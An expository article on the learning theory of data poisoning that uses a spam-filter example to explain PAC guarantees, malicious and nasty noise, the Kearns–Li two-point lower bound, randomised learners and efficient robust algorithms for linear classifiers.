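# Worst-case and real-world data distributions in the theory of data poisoning

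## What poisoning theorems say and why they cover every distribution

Data poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. For example, a mail provider trains its spam filter on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, and retrains it as new reports come in. A spammer can open a few hundred accounts, send advertisements to them and mark each message as legitimate. If the provider's software doesn't detect the false reports, the next version of the filter lets more advertisements through.

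Theorists have worked on this problem since 1985, when Leslie Valiant considered what happens if an adversary supplies some of the examples in the standard mathematical model of learning, which he had proposed a year earlier. Many later theorems hold for every possible data distribution, while many others are impossibility results, whose proofs construct one distribution on which learning fails. The mail provider has only its own users' mail, and what a theorem implies for that mail depends on details that are easy to miss.

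### Goals and means of an attacker

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make more mistakes in general, as when a spammer tries to make a filter less accurate on everybody's mail. Success is measured by the error on ordinary test data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker cares about only one input, such as a particular message due to go out tomorrow. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a filter might work normally except that it lets through any message with a certain odd string in its footer. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) describes backdoors as poisoning combined with an attack at test time, since the attacker must also put the trigger into the message.

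Attackers also differ in how they can change the training set. Gao and colleagues separate attackers who add examples, remove them, replace them or only flip their labels, each within a budget of b examples. The spammer with new accounts adds examples. A thief who takes over old accounts and reverses their past reports flips labels, and someone who has broken into the provider's stored training set can change it in any way. The corruption rate, written η, is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, and its value depends on whether it is measured against the total or only the clean data. An attacker who adds as many messages as there were clean ones controls 50% of the total, but the number added is 100% of the clean data. At rates near 1% the difference is negligible.

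The theorems often use two models of corruption, and in both η is a share of the whole training set. Under malicious noise, Valiant's model, each example independently has probability η of being one the attacker may replace, both message and label, with anything. Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker sees the whole clean training set first and then chooses which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the models so that the number of corrupted examples follows the same binomial distribution in both. The nasty attacker's only advantages are therefore seeing the clean set in advance and choosing which examples to corrupt.

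Choosing which messages to corrupt can help an attacker a great deal. Suppose 500 of 100,000 messages are legitimate invoices, and η is 1%. A nasty attacker can relabel all 500 invoices as spam, with about 500 changes to spare, leaving no legitimate invoices in the training set. A malicious attacker gets about 1,000 messages at random, of which about five are invoices. The attacker can turn all 1,000 into invoices marked as spam, which outnumber the correctly labeled invoices two to one. But about 495 correctly labeled invoices remain, so any learner that checks for conflicting labels can find them.

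Papers differ on what counts as poisoning. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, reserves the word for attackers who choose their examples and have a budget fixed in advance, and classifies malicious noise as noise. Gao and colleagues read the classical work on both models as a study of indiscriminate poisoning, a more convenient convention for studying what an attacker can achieve.

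### PAC learning and the order of the quantifiers

In these theorems, clean messages come independently from a data distribution D, which assigns probabilities to possible messages. A true rule labels each message as spam or legitimate. The learner is an algorithm that takes labelled messages and returns a rule from a set called the hypothesis class. Most of the theorems assume that the true rule is also in this class. The error of the returned rule is the probability that it mislabels a new clean message from D, even when the training messages were poisoned.

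Valiant's criterion, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner returns a rule with error at most ε. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that ε is needed because some messages are so rare that no reasonable sample contains them, and δ is needed because any sample may by bad luck be unrepresentative.

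Without an attacker the numbers are modest. For a finite hypothesis class H, a learner that returns any rule consistent with all its examples meets the criterion once it has

m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples. Suppose the filter looks at 20 words, and a rule flags a message when certain words are present and certain others absent. Each word is required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence the formula gives 532 messages. Nothing about the mail enters the calculation. It may be in any language, and its words may occur together in any pattern.

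With an attacker, a guarantee of this type has the following form:

*There is a learner such that, for every D, for every true rule in the class and for every attacker with corruption rate η, the returned rule has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.*

The learner chooses an algorithm first, so that one algorithm has to work for every distribution. Because the attacker acts last, the attack can exploit the algorithm, the distribution and the true rule. ε can no longer be arbitrarily small, because it now depends on η.

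A short argument shows how such a guarantee can hold with no assumption on D. When the noise is nasty, the learner can use empirical risk minimisation, which returns the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The attacker has changed a share η of the examples, so the true rule disagrees with at most that share, and the returned rule does no worse. Restoring the original examples can create new disagreements only where the attacker had made changes, so the returned rule disagrees with at most 2η of the clean sample. If the sample is large enough to represent D well, the error on fresh mail is about 2η at most. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that 2η is also the best that any learner can achieve across all distributions if it must return a deterministic rule, one that always gives the same answer to the same message.

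### Reasons for quantifying over every distribution

Servedio argues for leaving D arbitrary on the grounds that little may be known about the setting in which a learner will have to work, so the model should assume as little as possible about it. A mail provider, for example, knows the distribution of its mail only through a sample, and it cannot simply estimate D from that sample if the sample may be poisoned.

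A distribution-free guarantee also still holds when the inputs are represented differently. If an engineer feeds the filter combinations of words instead of single words, the distribution of the inputs changes greatly, and a theorem that assumes, say, independent words no longer applies. Some techniques depend on distribution-free guarantees. Boosting, for example, turns a learner that is slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. Servedio points out that it always works in the distribution-free model but can fail when the learner's guarantee covers only the uniform distribution.

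The third reason is mathematical: if D can be any distribution, a single number determines which classes can be learned. The VC dimension of a hypothesis class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Consider rules that flag a message when its score exceeds some threshold. These rules can give one message either label, but they cannot give two messages with different scores all four combinations of labels, because no threshold flags the lower score and passes the higher. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and Blanc and colleagues recall that the same condition determines whether a learner can reach an error of order η under malicious or nasty noise, if computation time is ignored. This equivalence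 does not hold for a single fixed D. For example, if all mail consisted of one repeated message, any class would be easy to learn, whatever its VC dimension.

The proviso about computing time matters a lot because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is typically intractable. For algorithms that must run in reasonable time, the theory of poisoning changes depending on whether they must work for every distribution or only one. Blanc and colleagues prove that if a class is efficiently learnable for every D under malicious noise, it is also efficiently learnable for every D under nasty noise at the same rate, though the error rises from τ to about τ(1 − η) + η.

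Their proof treats deleting clean examples as a change to D. A learner that works for every D also works for the altered distribution, so it has error τ on the share 1 − η of the data that the attacker left in place, though it may be wrong on all of the deleted share η. This argument fails when D is fixed, because the learner's guarantee does not cover the altered distribution. For the uniform distribution, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct classes for which efficient algorithms tolerate malicious noise at some rate η but fail under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, or at any smaller fraction chosen in advance. They call the class in this proof artificial, so a result for an ordinary distribution can still depend on something contrived, in this case the set of rules.

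Blanc's later paper calculates how much the guaranteed error rises when the learner does not know D. It allows randomised rules, which answer "spam" with some probability, and assumes unlimited data. Under nasty noise, the lowest error that a single learner can guarantee for all distributions is then 3η/2, compared with η for a learner that knows D. The larger figure follows from the formula above when τ is the best error under malicious noise, η/(2(1 − η)), which gives η/2 + η. At a corruption rate of 4%, knowing D lowers the guaranteed error from 6% to 4%. A large enough sample of unlabelled messages that the attacker has not touched is sufficient for this improvement, even without a full description of D. A provider with a trustworthy archive of old mail might have such a sample, though Blanc leaves open whether any comparably efficient algorithm can exploit it.

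### What a guarantee and an impossibility imply for one dataset

Impossibility theorems deny the guarantee, and denial turns the quantifiers round:

*For every learner there are a distribution D, a true rule and an attacker for which the learner fails.*

A PAC learning guarantee must hold for every distribution D, so a single D on which the learner lacks the desired property is enough to prove a negative result. Diochnos calls this a weak spot of PAC learning. The distribution can be artificial, and the learner still lacks the property "in a distribution-free sense", however well it does on other distributions. The best-known theorem of this type, the limit Kearns and Li proved for malicious noise in 1993, uses a distribution with just two inputs.

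A distribution-free guarantee covers the mail provider's data, because its mail is one of the distributions. A distribution-free impossibility result shows that some data would defeat the filter, but the provider's data may or may not do so. The result also means that no learner meets the stated standard on all data, so any defence that claims to meet it must rely on an assumption about the data, and a buyer can ask what that assumption is.

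The guarantee holds for every distribution D, but it has other conditions. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution that the filter will face in use, and mail changes from month to month. The true rule must lie in or near the hypothesis class, and the corruption rate must stay below the assumed η. The guaranteed bound on damage must also be large enough for the worst D, so it may be far above what any attacker could do to this particular mail. A theorem that assumes a specific distribution, such as a Gaussian, carries an additional risk, because real data that don't fit the assumption may be harder to protect than the theorem suggests.

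The learning curve of an algorithm on a given D is its error as a function of the number of training examples. Bousquet (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, objects that PAC theory bounds only the upper envelope of these curves over all D, whereas in practice the data source is usually fixed while the amount of data varies. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) points out that a PAC lower bound may use a different worst-case distribution at each sample size. A D that causes high error at 1,000 examples may be harmless at 2,000, where a different D is the worst case, so there may be no single D on which the learner does badly at every sample size.

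Bousquet's alternative still requires good behaviour on every D but lets the constants depend on D. In that setting, the error of the best learner for a given class falls at one of only three rates: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n for n examples, or arbitrarily slowly. The result assumes clean data and a true rule in the class, so it does not measure the harm from poisoning, but it shows how much a worst-case bound can leave out about learning on each fixed D.

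Some negative results do reach the provider's own mail. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, trace the older impossibility proofs to a "carefully chosen pathological distribution" and study attackers who have no control over D. Their attacker gets to replace each training example with probability p and may use only correctly labelled replacements. The theorem has this form:

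*For every D, and for every learner that sometimes gets the target input wrong even without poisoning, there is an attacker who makes that mistake more likely.*

This negative result holds for every distribution D, so having unusual mail does not exempt the provider. The theorem may not apply, however, if the learner fails to meet its condition. How far the attacker can raise the error depends on how often the learner failed before the attack. The same is true of the attacks that later authors derived from concentration of measure in high dimensions.

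### Worst-case attackers and worst-case distributions

The security principle of assuming the worst supports a worst-case attacker, but it does not justify an artificial D. A spammer reads about the filter, tries things out and keeps what works, so a defence that works only against clumsy attackers will soon fail. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) connects the growing interest in adversaries who see the data before corrupting them with this worst-case, security view of machine learning.

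The distribution, by contrast, comes from honest users, who write mail for their own reasons and not to make the filter fail. This distinction is easy to miss because the mathematics does not depend on it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) presents its model as a game in which the adversary first selects D. Nature then draws a training sample and a target example from D, and the adversary, after seeing both, alters up to a share η of the sample. This is a harmless way to write "for every D", but as a description of a threat it would mean that the spammer controls everyone else's mail.

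In the spam filter example, the attacker does have some influence over the clean distribution D. Spammers write the spam, and spam that users report correctly is part of D, so spammers can change D without corrupting any labels, for instance by making their advertisements resemble invoices. They cannot influence the legitimate mail. How much of D an attacker can influence depends on the application, but the usual theorems model it as either none or all.

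### Stand-ins for real data

If worst-case distributions are too pessimistic, researchers can instead prove theorems about distributions that arise in practice. These have no agreed definition, so researchers use substitutes, and the choice of substitute largely determines what their results can be used for.

Theorists most often use parametric families of distributions. Gao and colleagues, for example, count as natural both the uniform distribution on a sphere and the isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. For yes-or-no features, the usual choice is the uniform distribution, under which each of the filter's words would appear in half of all messages, independently of the others. Servedio grants that such assumptions arguably go against the spirit of the PAC model, but defends them because they allow many results.

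One of his examples, which involves no attacker, shows where the gain comes from. A rule is a list of templates, each requiring certain words to be present or absent, and it flags any message that fits at least one template. Under the uniform distribution, a template with t conditions fits a random message with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the learner can ignore long templates and learn far faster than any known method that works for every D. But real spammers reuse text, so twenty words that occur together in one message may occur together in ten thousand copies of it, and the long templates that the learner ignores are the ones that would be useful in a filter.

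Another approach is to assume only that the data has some measurable property. The usual one is the margin, the distance between the clean examples and the boundary that separates the classes. Blanc's work suggests a second, the absence of "heavy" inputs. The proof that deterministic rules cannot beat an error of 2η relies on a heavy input, a single message that makes up 2η of all mail and that two candidate rules label differently. Blanc shows that where no input is heavy, deterministic rules can do about as well as randomised ones, so the 2η limit no longer applies. A provider could easily check for heavy inputs by counting duplicates. However, these properties have to be measured, and the available data may be poisoned. An attacker can make a wide margin look narrow by adding a few messages close to the boundary, or make an input look heavy when it isn't by flooding the training set with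 copies.

Experimenters use benchmark datasets. Gao and colleagues, who also proved theorems, attacked four kinds of model on real data and found that the more accurate methods, including convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, a result that theorems about spheres would not have predicted. Such experiments cover only the datasets and attacks that the experimenters tried, so a high error after poisoning is firm evidence of weakness on that data, but a low error may only mean that nobody has found the right attack yet.

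## The two-point distribution behind the limit on malicious noise

When Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, he suggested that learning might be feasible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li made this precise in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They showed that a learner that guarantees an error below ε on every distribution can tolerate malicious noise only at rates below ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than ε. For example, if a spam filter has to be more than 99% accurate whatever the mail looks like, an attacker who controls just under 1% of the training messages makes that guarantee impossible. More data or faster computers don't change this. The short proof uses a distribution with only two inputs.

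### The proof

Kearns and Li let the learner ask for spam and legitimate examples separately. Diochnos proves the theorem for a single stream of examples, which is closer to how a mail provider collects reports.

The hypothesis class must contain two rules that agree on some input u and disagree on another input v, as almost any class does. For example, in a filter that looks at 20 words, rule A could flag every message that contains the first 19, and rule B could flag only messages that contain all 20. Both rules flag u, a message with all 20 words, but only A flags v, which lacks just the twentieth.

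Suppose that all mail consists of these two messages, u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε, where ε is below 1/2. A rule that is wrong about either message has an error of at least ε, so a learner that wants an error below ε has to get both right. Whenever the attacker gets to replace an example, the replacement is v with the wrong label. At the rate η = ε/(1 + ε), the training data have this composition:

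| Training example | Share | ε = 0.1, η ≈ 9.1% | ε = 0.01, η ≈ 0.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, correct label | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| v, correct label | (1 − η)ε | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| v, wrong label | η | 9.1% | 0.99% |

The two rows for v are equal because this η solves (1 − η)ε = η. With ε = 0.1 and 11,000 training messages, the attacker controls about 1,000. The other 10,000 are about 9,000 copies of u and 1,000 correctly labelled copies of v. The learner therefore sees v marked as spam about 1,000 times and as legitimate about 1,000 times. The training data look the same whether A is the true rule and the "legitimate" marks are false, or B is the true rule and the "spam" marks are false. With ε = 0.01, the attacker needs only about 100 falsely labelled copies of v among 10,100 messages.

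The learner's output depends only on the training data, so each possible output has the same probability whether A or B is true. If the learner gets v right 90% of the time when A is true, it gets v wrong 90% of the time when B is true. No learner can do better than 50% in both cases, but the PAC criterion requires success with probability 1 − δ, for any δ the user chooses. An attacker with a rate above ε/(1 + ε) can use the surplus chances to return honest examples, so the same argument applies.

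Kearns and Li call this technique the method of induced distributions. The attack turns D and the true rule into a new distribution of labelled examples, and if two different rules induce the same distribution, no learner can tell which is true. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives the learner a more exact estimate of the even split in v's labels. Many other negative results in learning theory show only that a learner needs a larger sample.

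### What the attack uses

Kearns and Li allow the adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the learner's internal state, but the attack in their proof needs neither. The attacker only has to know the correct label of v and give the same reply every time, which an ordinary spammer could do.

The attack needs wrong labels, as Mahloujifar (2018) points out, and the freedom to choose which message carries them. Suppose the attacker could only change the labels of randomly selected messages. Among 11,000 messages there would be about 1,100 copies of v, and at a rate of 9.1% the attacker could relabel about 100 of them. Correct labels on v would still outnumber wrong ones by ten to one. Diochnos shows that empirical risk minimisation, given enough data, works against this weaker attacker at any rate below one half. The limit near ε arises because a malicious attacker can concentrate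 the whole budget on v.

The attacker in the proof is realistic, but D is less ordinary. It depends on ε, because the mass of v is exactly the error that the learner is trying to beat. Kearns and Li made no assumption about the errors because they made none about the distribution. It seemed inconsistent to them to require algorithms to work for any D and then assume that the errors have some convenient form. The worst-case attacker and the worst-case distribution thus entered the theory together.

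Suppose D stays fixed, with v making up 10% of the mail, and the corruption rate drops to 1%. Then v appears with the correct label in 9.9% of the training examples and with the wrong label in 1%, so a learner that follows the majority gets v right and has no error. At a corruption rate of 9.1%, the same learner can misclassify every copy of v. This distribution is therefore harmless below that rate, and the theorem uses a different distribution for each ε.

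At the threshold, however, no distribution is worse than the two-point distribution for a learner that returns a deterministic rule. As under nasty noise, empirical risk minimisation returns a rule that disagrees with at most a share η of the training examples. Even if all these disagreements fall on honest examples, which make up 1 − η of the data, the rule is wrong on at most η/(1 − η) of them. With a large enough sample, that also bounds its error on fresh mail from any D. At η = ε/(1 + ε) the bound equals ε, the same error that the two-point distribution forces.

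### From two points to any distribution

A simple extension of the proof covers any distribution D, not just one on two points. Let A and B be any two admissible rules, meaning that either could be the true one, and let d be their disagreement mass, the probability under D that they give different answers. The attacker draws inputs from D restricted to the region where A and B disagree and gives each one the wrong label.

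Honest examples from the region make up (1 − η)d of the training data, and false ones make up η. The two shares are equal when

η = d/(1 + d).

Since the attacker draws from the same restricted distribution as the honest users, the balance holds at every input in the region as well as in total. The training data then look the same whether A or B is true. The formula can be rewritten as η/(1 − η) = d, which means the attacker has to supply one example for each honest example in the region.

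Wherever A and B differ, any answer is wrong under one of them. The learner's error if A is true and its error if B is true therefore add up to at least d, so at least one of these errors is d/2 or more. The two-point proof gives the full d for deterministic rules because A and B differ on a single input, and the rule's one answer there must be wrong under A or B. On a region with many inputs, a rule can match A on one half and B on the other, so its error is only d/2 in either case.

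Knowing D does not help the learner here. In the example with ε = 0.1, a provider that knew the true share of v would notice that v makes up 18% of the training data instead of 10%. It would then know that the attack was at v, but not which labels there were false. If a trusted member of staff reads one message from the disagreement region and labels it correctly, only one of the two rules remains possible. With many candidate rules, the provider needs more such labels.

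A nasty attacker, who may also choose which examples to replace, needs to corrupt less of the data. Relabeling half of the honest examples in the region is enough, which takes a rate of d/2. For a disagreement mass of 10%, the rate is 5% of the training data, compared with 9.1% under malicious noise. The ratio between the two rates is closer to one for large regions. At d = 1/2, they are 25% and 33%.

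In robust statistics, the quantity that governs such limits is called the modulus of continuity. It is the largest difference in the answer between two distributions that a given amount of contamination can make indistinguishable. For malicious noise at rate η, the corresponding quantity is the largest disagreement mass between any two admissible rules that does not exceed η/(1 − η). No learner can avoid an error of half this mass. It depends on both D and the class, and two-point data are a convenient way to make it as large as possible.

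### Smooth data and separate clusters

Two linear rules on smooth data can disagree on any small share of the data. For an isotropic Gaussian, two rules whose boundaries are straight lines crossing at the centre at an angle θ disagree on a share θ/180° of the data, and the same formula holds for planes in any number of dimensions. At a corruption rate of 1%, the attacker can make two boundaries 1.8 degrees apart indistinguishable, which forces an error of about 0.5%. At 9.1%, the angle is 18 degrees and the forced error is 5%.

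The limit of Kearns and Li therefore still holds on Gaussian data, but at half the size, because the learner can choose the line halfway between the two candidates, which disagrees with each of them on d/2 of the inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the exact shape of the Gaussian. Whenever the data have a density, tilting the boundary slightly more changes the answers on a slightly larger share of the inputs, so the attacker can find a pair of rules to suit any small budget. The theorem's artificial distribution is therefore not a good reason to dismiss it.

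Clustered data can be harder to poison. Suppose the mail falls into two equally common clusters, and every admissible rule must give all the messages in a cluster the same label. Two different rules then disagree on at least one whole cluster, so the smallest possible d is 1/2, and the attacker needs a corruption rate of 1/3. Below that rate, a majority vote within each cluster recovers the true rule. At η = 20%, for example, 1,000 training messages contain about 400 honest ones from each cluster. Even if the attacker puts all 200 false messages in one cluster, the honest ones outvote them, so the error is zero, although the bound η/(1 − η) that holds for every D would allow 25%.

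This protection comes from the restriction on the rules as much as from the gap between the clusters. If the provider fits the best straight line to the same data without requiring it to leave the clusters whole, the attacker can do much more. The attacker places the 200 false messages inside one cluster, towards the side that faces the other, at a depth where a line that matches all their false labels has to cut off slightly fewer than 200 honest messages. That line disagrees with fewer labels than the true rule does, so empirical risk minimisation selects it. It misclassifies almost 200 of the 800 honest messages, or nearly the full 25%. The cluster structure helps only if the learner uses it and the provider is right that no true rule divides a cluster.

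Real mail probably combines both cases, with some large, clearly separate groups and a long tail of small ones. In the earlier example, a provider's 100,000 training messages include about 500 legitimate invoices. If the class contains two rules that differ only on invoices, d is 0.5%, and an attacker with a corruption rate of about 0.5% can match the honest invoices with an equal number of mislabeled ones. The learner can detect that the labels conflict but can't tell which half is honest. The forced error is only 0.25% of all mail, but that is half of the invoices. A deterministic filter that classifies invoices as a group could block all of them and still be 99.5% accurate.

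### Randomised predictions and the attainable error

The proof of the theorem assumes that the learned rule always gives v the same label. A rule that labels v by a fair coin toss each time is wrong on v half the time, whichever rule is true, so its average error is ε/2, which is below ε. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but this cannot be right for the theorem as proved above if the error is averaged over the tosses.

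Blanc recounts what happened next. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner, randomised or not, can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η). They could approach this value only with a sample larger than the whole set of possible inputs, which lets the learner memorise. With a sample of reasonable size they reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η), and they asked whether one could do better. Blanc's paper of April 2026 answers the question: a sample proportional to the VC dimension is enough to come as close as desired to

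½ · η/(1 − η).

To keep the error below 10% on every distribution, a learner with deterministic rules needs η below 9.1%, while a randomised one can tolerate up to 16.7%. For an error of 1%, randomisation raises the tolerable rate from 0.99% to 1.96%. Randomisation roughly doubles the tolerable corruption rate at a given accuracy, but that rate must still be small for the learner to achieve high accuracy on every D.

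Blanc's learner isn't told which examples are honest, so it looks for predictions that would have a small error on every subset that could be the honest one. It keeps a weighted mixture of rules from the class. In each round it finds the rule under which its current predictions would do worst and shifts some weight towards it. Finding this rule is empirical risk minimisation with weights on the examples, so the method is efficient if that minimisation is, though for many classes it isn't. To classify a message, the learner usually draws seven rules at random from the final mixture and takes their majority vote, but with probability 3/19 it draws only one and uses that. It doesn't take the corruption rate as an input.

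Blanc proves that the majority votes are necessary. For some classes, even of VC dimension 1, a learner that draws one rule from a mixture over the original class cannot reach the optimal error. The best probabilities also depend on the type of attack. Suppose two thirds of the training labels for a disputed message are "spam". A learner with the optimal guarantee against malicious noise must flag the message with probability at least 3/4. Against an attacker who can only change labels, the optimal guarantee requires a probability of at most 2/3, so no single algorithm is optimal against both.

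Under malicious noise at rate η, two rules that disagree with probability d = η/(1 − η) on a point drawn from the data distribution D force an error of at least d/2. For linear rules on Gaussian data, such a pair exists for every η below one half. Blanc's learner matches this lower bound without knowing D. Knowing a smooth distribution therefore does not reduce the worst-case error over true rules under malicious noise, although it does help against nasty noise.

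If A and B are equally likely to be true, randomising does not lower a provider's average error. A learner that guesses one label for v and sticks to it is either right about all copies of v or wrong about all of them, so its error averages ε/2. A learner that flips a coin for each copy is wrong about half of them whether A or B is true, so its error is ε/2 in both cases. Randomising therefore helps a provider that must guarantee a maximum error, but customers may not like a filter that treats identical messages differently.

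When no input is heavy, Blanc avoids this by fixing the outcome of the coin toss for each possible message in advance, so that the mistakes average out over many different messages. The additional error is at most on the order of the square root of the most common message's share of the mail. If that share is one in 10,000, the square root is 1%. At a corruption rate of 1%, randomising only lowers the guaranteed error from about 1% to 0.5%, so the additional error could cancel the gain. The bound is useful only if the most common message's share is well below one in 40,000, and a bulk advertisement can easily exceed that. A simpler remedy for very common messages is to have a person read each one once and record its label, so that mislabelled copies in the training data no longer matter.

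## Linear classifiers under malicious noise as assumptions on the data are added

Empirical risk minimisation comes close to the lowest possible error under malicious noise, but it is NP-hard for linear classifiers, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution. A mail provider therefore needs a different algorithm, and how much poison the known efficient algorithms can tolerate depends on what the provider can assume about its mail.

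A linear classifier gives each of d features a weight and flags a message if the weighted sum w·x is positive, where w is the list of weights and x is the list of features. (From here on, d is the number of features, not a disagreement mass.) Theorists call such a rule a halfspace because its boundary cuts the space of possible messages in two. When every label is correct, linear programming quickly finds a rule that fits them all. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows at most polynomially with d and 1/ε.

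### From ε/d to a constant

With no assumption on D, Kearns and Li found an efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε/d, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A learner for clean data needs about m = d/ε messages. At a corruption rate of (ln m)/m, a sample of that size is entirely clean with probability about 1/m, so if the provider draws several times m fresh samples, at least one is probably clean. The provider runs the learner on each sample and keeps the rule that does best on further data. With 1,000 features and a target error of 1%, m is about 100,000, and the method tolerates about 12 false messages in every 100,000. With a million features and the same target error, it tolerates fewer than two in ten million.

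To do better, theorists first assumed that the inputs have a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is a concave function. The density halfway between two points is then at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. Log-concave data have no gaps, and their tails fall off at least exponentially. Gaussian, exponential and logistic distributions are log-concave, as is the uniform distribution on any convex shape. Features that record whether a word is present are not log-concave, nor are data in several well-separated clusters.

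In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) gave an efficient algorithm that tolerates a noise rate of order ε on log-concave data that are isotropic, meaning centred at zero with the same variance in every direction. This rate is within a constant factor of the statistical limit and does not depend on the number of features, d. They report that earlier algorithms for the uniform distribution on a sphere tolerated only ε/√d and then ε/d^(1/4). The second removed pairs of examples that were unusually close together, since uncorrupted examples in high dimensions rarely are.

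Their own algorithm works in stages. It starts with a rough rule and uses only the messages in a band near that rule's boundary. All the rules still under consideration nearly agree outside the band, so classifying most of the band correctly reduces the error by a constant factor. The next stage uses a narrower band. For a target error ε of 1%, the last band holds roughly 1% of the honest mail. If an attacker corrupts 0.1% of the mail and puts every false message in that band, the false messages make up only about a tenth of it, but at a corruption rate of 1% they would equal the honest ones in number. The tolerated corruption rate therefore has to shrink with ε.

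Other researchers instead assumed that the data have a margin γ. For inputs scaled to length at most 1, an algorithm by Long and Servedio tolerates a malicious noise rate of order εγ·√log(1/γ) on any such distribution. Since γ is often small, this rate can be as low as the ε/d achievable without assumptions on the data.

For a long time the two approaches seemed incompatible. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, notes that isotropic distributions rule out a reasonable margin. For example, 8% of a Gaussian lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of any boundary through its centre. He therefore assumed that the data form a few log-concave clusters with their centres away from the boundary. On such data, the support vector machine, a standard method that predates this theory, tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order γ, the margin, whatever the target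 error ε. The target error affects only the required margin, which is of order log(1/ε)/√d. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, changed the algorithm so that the tolerated noise rate no longer depends on γ either.

| Assumption on the clean data | Malicious noise that an efficient algorithm tolerates | The rate shrinks with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
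| None | order ε/d | more features, lower target error | Kearns and Li |
| Isotropic and log-concave | order ε | lower target error | Awasthi and colleagues |
| Margin γ and log-concave clusters | order γ | smaller margin | Talwar |
| Margin γ and log-concave clusters | a constant | none of these | Shen |

The last two results do not contradict the limit of ε/(1 + ε), which holds only if there are two admissible rules that disagree on just a small share of the mail. If every admissible boundary must stay clear of all the clusters, two admissible rules either agree on nearly all of a cluster or disagree on nearly all of it.

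### How clean neighbours outvote the poison

A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss. With y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, the loss on one example is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)).

The loss is zero if the example is on the correct side with a score of at least 1, and otherwise it rises in proportion to the shortfall. Because the function is convex, an efficient algorithm can minimise its total over the training set. Each example that falls short of a score of 1 pulls w in the direction yx, and at the minimum the pulls balance. (A cap of 1/γ on the length of w complicates the proof, but the idea is the same.)

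Suppose the learned rule gets an honest message wrong. Once each input is multiplied by its label, the other honest examples that fall short by nearly the same amount lie in a thin slab, which Talwar calls a pancake, parallel to the learned boundary. If the pancake extends at most γ/2 to either side of the misclassified message, every example in it falls short of a score of 1 and therefore pulls on w. The margin guarantees that each of these pulls moves w towards the true rule by at least γ. If the pancake holds a share ρ of the n training examples, the total pull towards the true rule is at least ργn. When this is greater than the most the false examples can exert, the pulls can't balance, so the learned rule can't have been the minimum. The learned rule therefore correctly classifies any honest message whose pancake contains enough honest examples.

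Talwar's "dense pancakes" condition requires that, whichever direction the learned boundary faces, most honest messages have enough other honest messages at about the same distance from it. These neighbours make up a message's pancake. Log-concave clusters satisfy the condition because most of a cluster lies within a few standard deviations of its centre in every direction. Shen proves that with k equally large clusters, all but a small share of honest messages have pancakes that contain at least 1/(4k) of the clean sample.

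The strength of the opposing pull depends on what the attacker can change. A malicious attacker can make all the false examples identical, so that ηn vectors of length 1 add up to a pull of ηn. Talwar requires the clean pull to be at least twice as strong, so the tolerated rate is about ργ/2. An attacker who can only flip labels must use the inputs honest users supply. These point in many directions, so their sum in any one direction is only about ηn/√d. The margin is also at least of order 1/√d, so the dimension cancels, and Talwar's theorem allows a constant share of flipped labels with almost no effect on accuracy.

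Shen's algorithm takes most of this advantage away from the malicious attacker. If many false examples point the same way, the data have an unusually large variance in that direction. The algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted variance is below a bound σ² in every direction. The weights must add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper limit on the share of false examples, so the algorithm can't just discard the data. A linear program finds suitable weights, and the algorithm then minimises the weighted hinge loss.

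It never finds out which examples are false. An attacker can submit messages that look like honest ones, and these keep their full weight, but they also pull in scattered directions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted false examples together can pull no harder than

σ · √ξ · n.

If σ is 0.01 and 1% of the examples are false, this is 0.001n, a tenth of the 0.01n pull that aligned false examples could exert without the weights. In Shen's theorem, σ and γ both shrink like 1/√d, so the comparison with the clean pull of ργn no longer depends on the dimension, and the tolerated noise rate is a constant.

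### The size of the constant

Shen proves a constant of 2⁻³², or about one false example in four billion. The theorem also requires 2¹⁷ · d · log⁴(8d/(εδ)) training examples. For 1,000 features, an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this is about 14 trillion messages, of which the attacker may control about 3,300. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider with 100,000 messages, even if only one of them is false.

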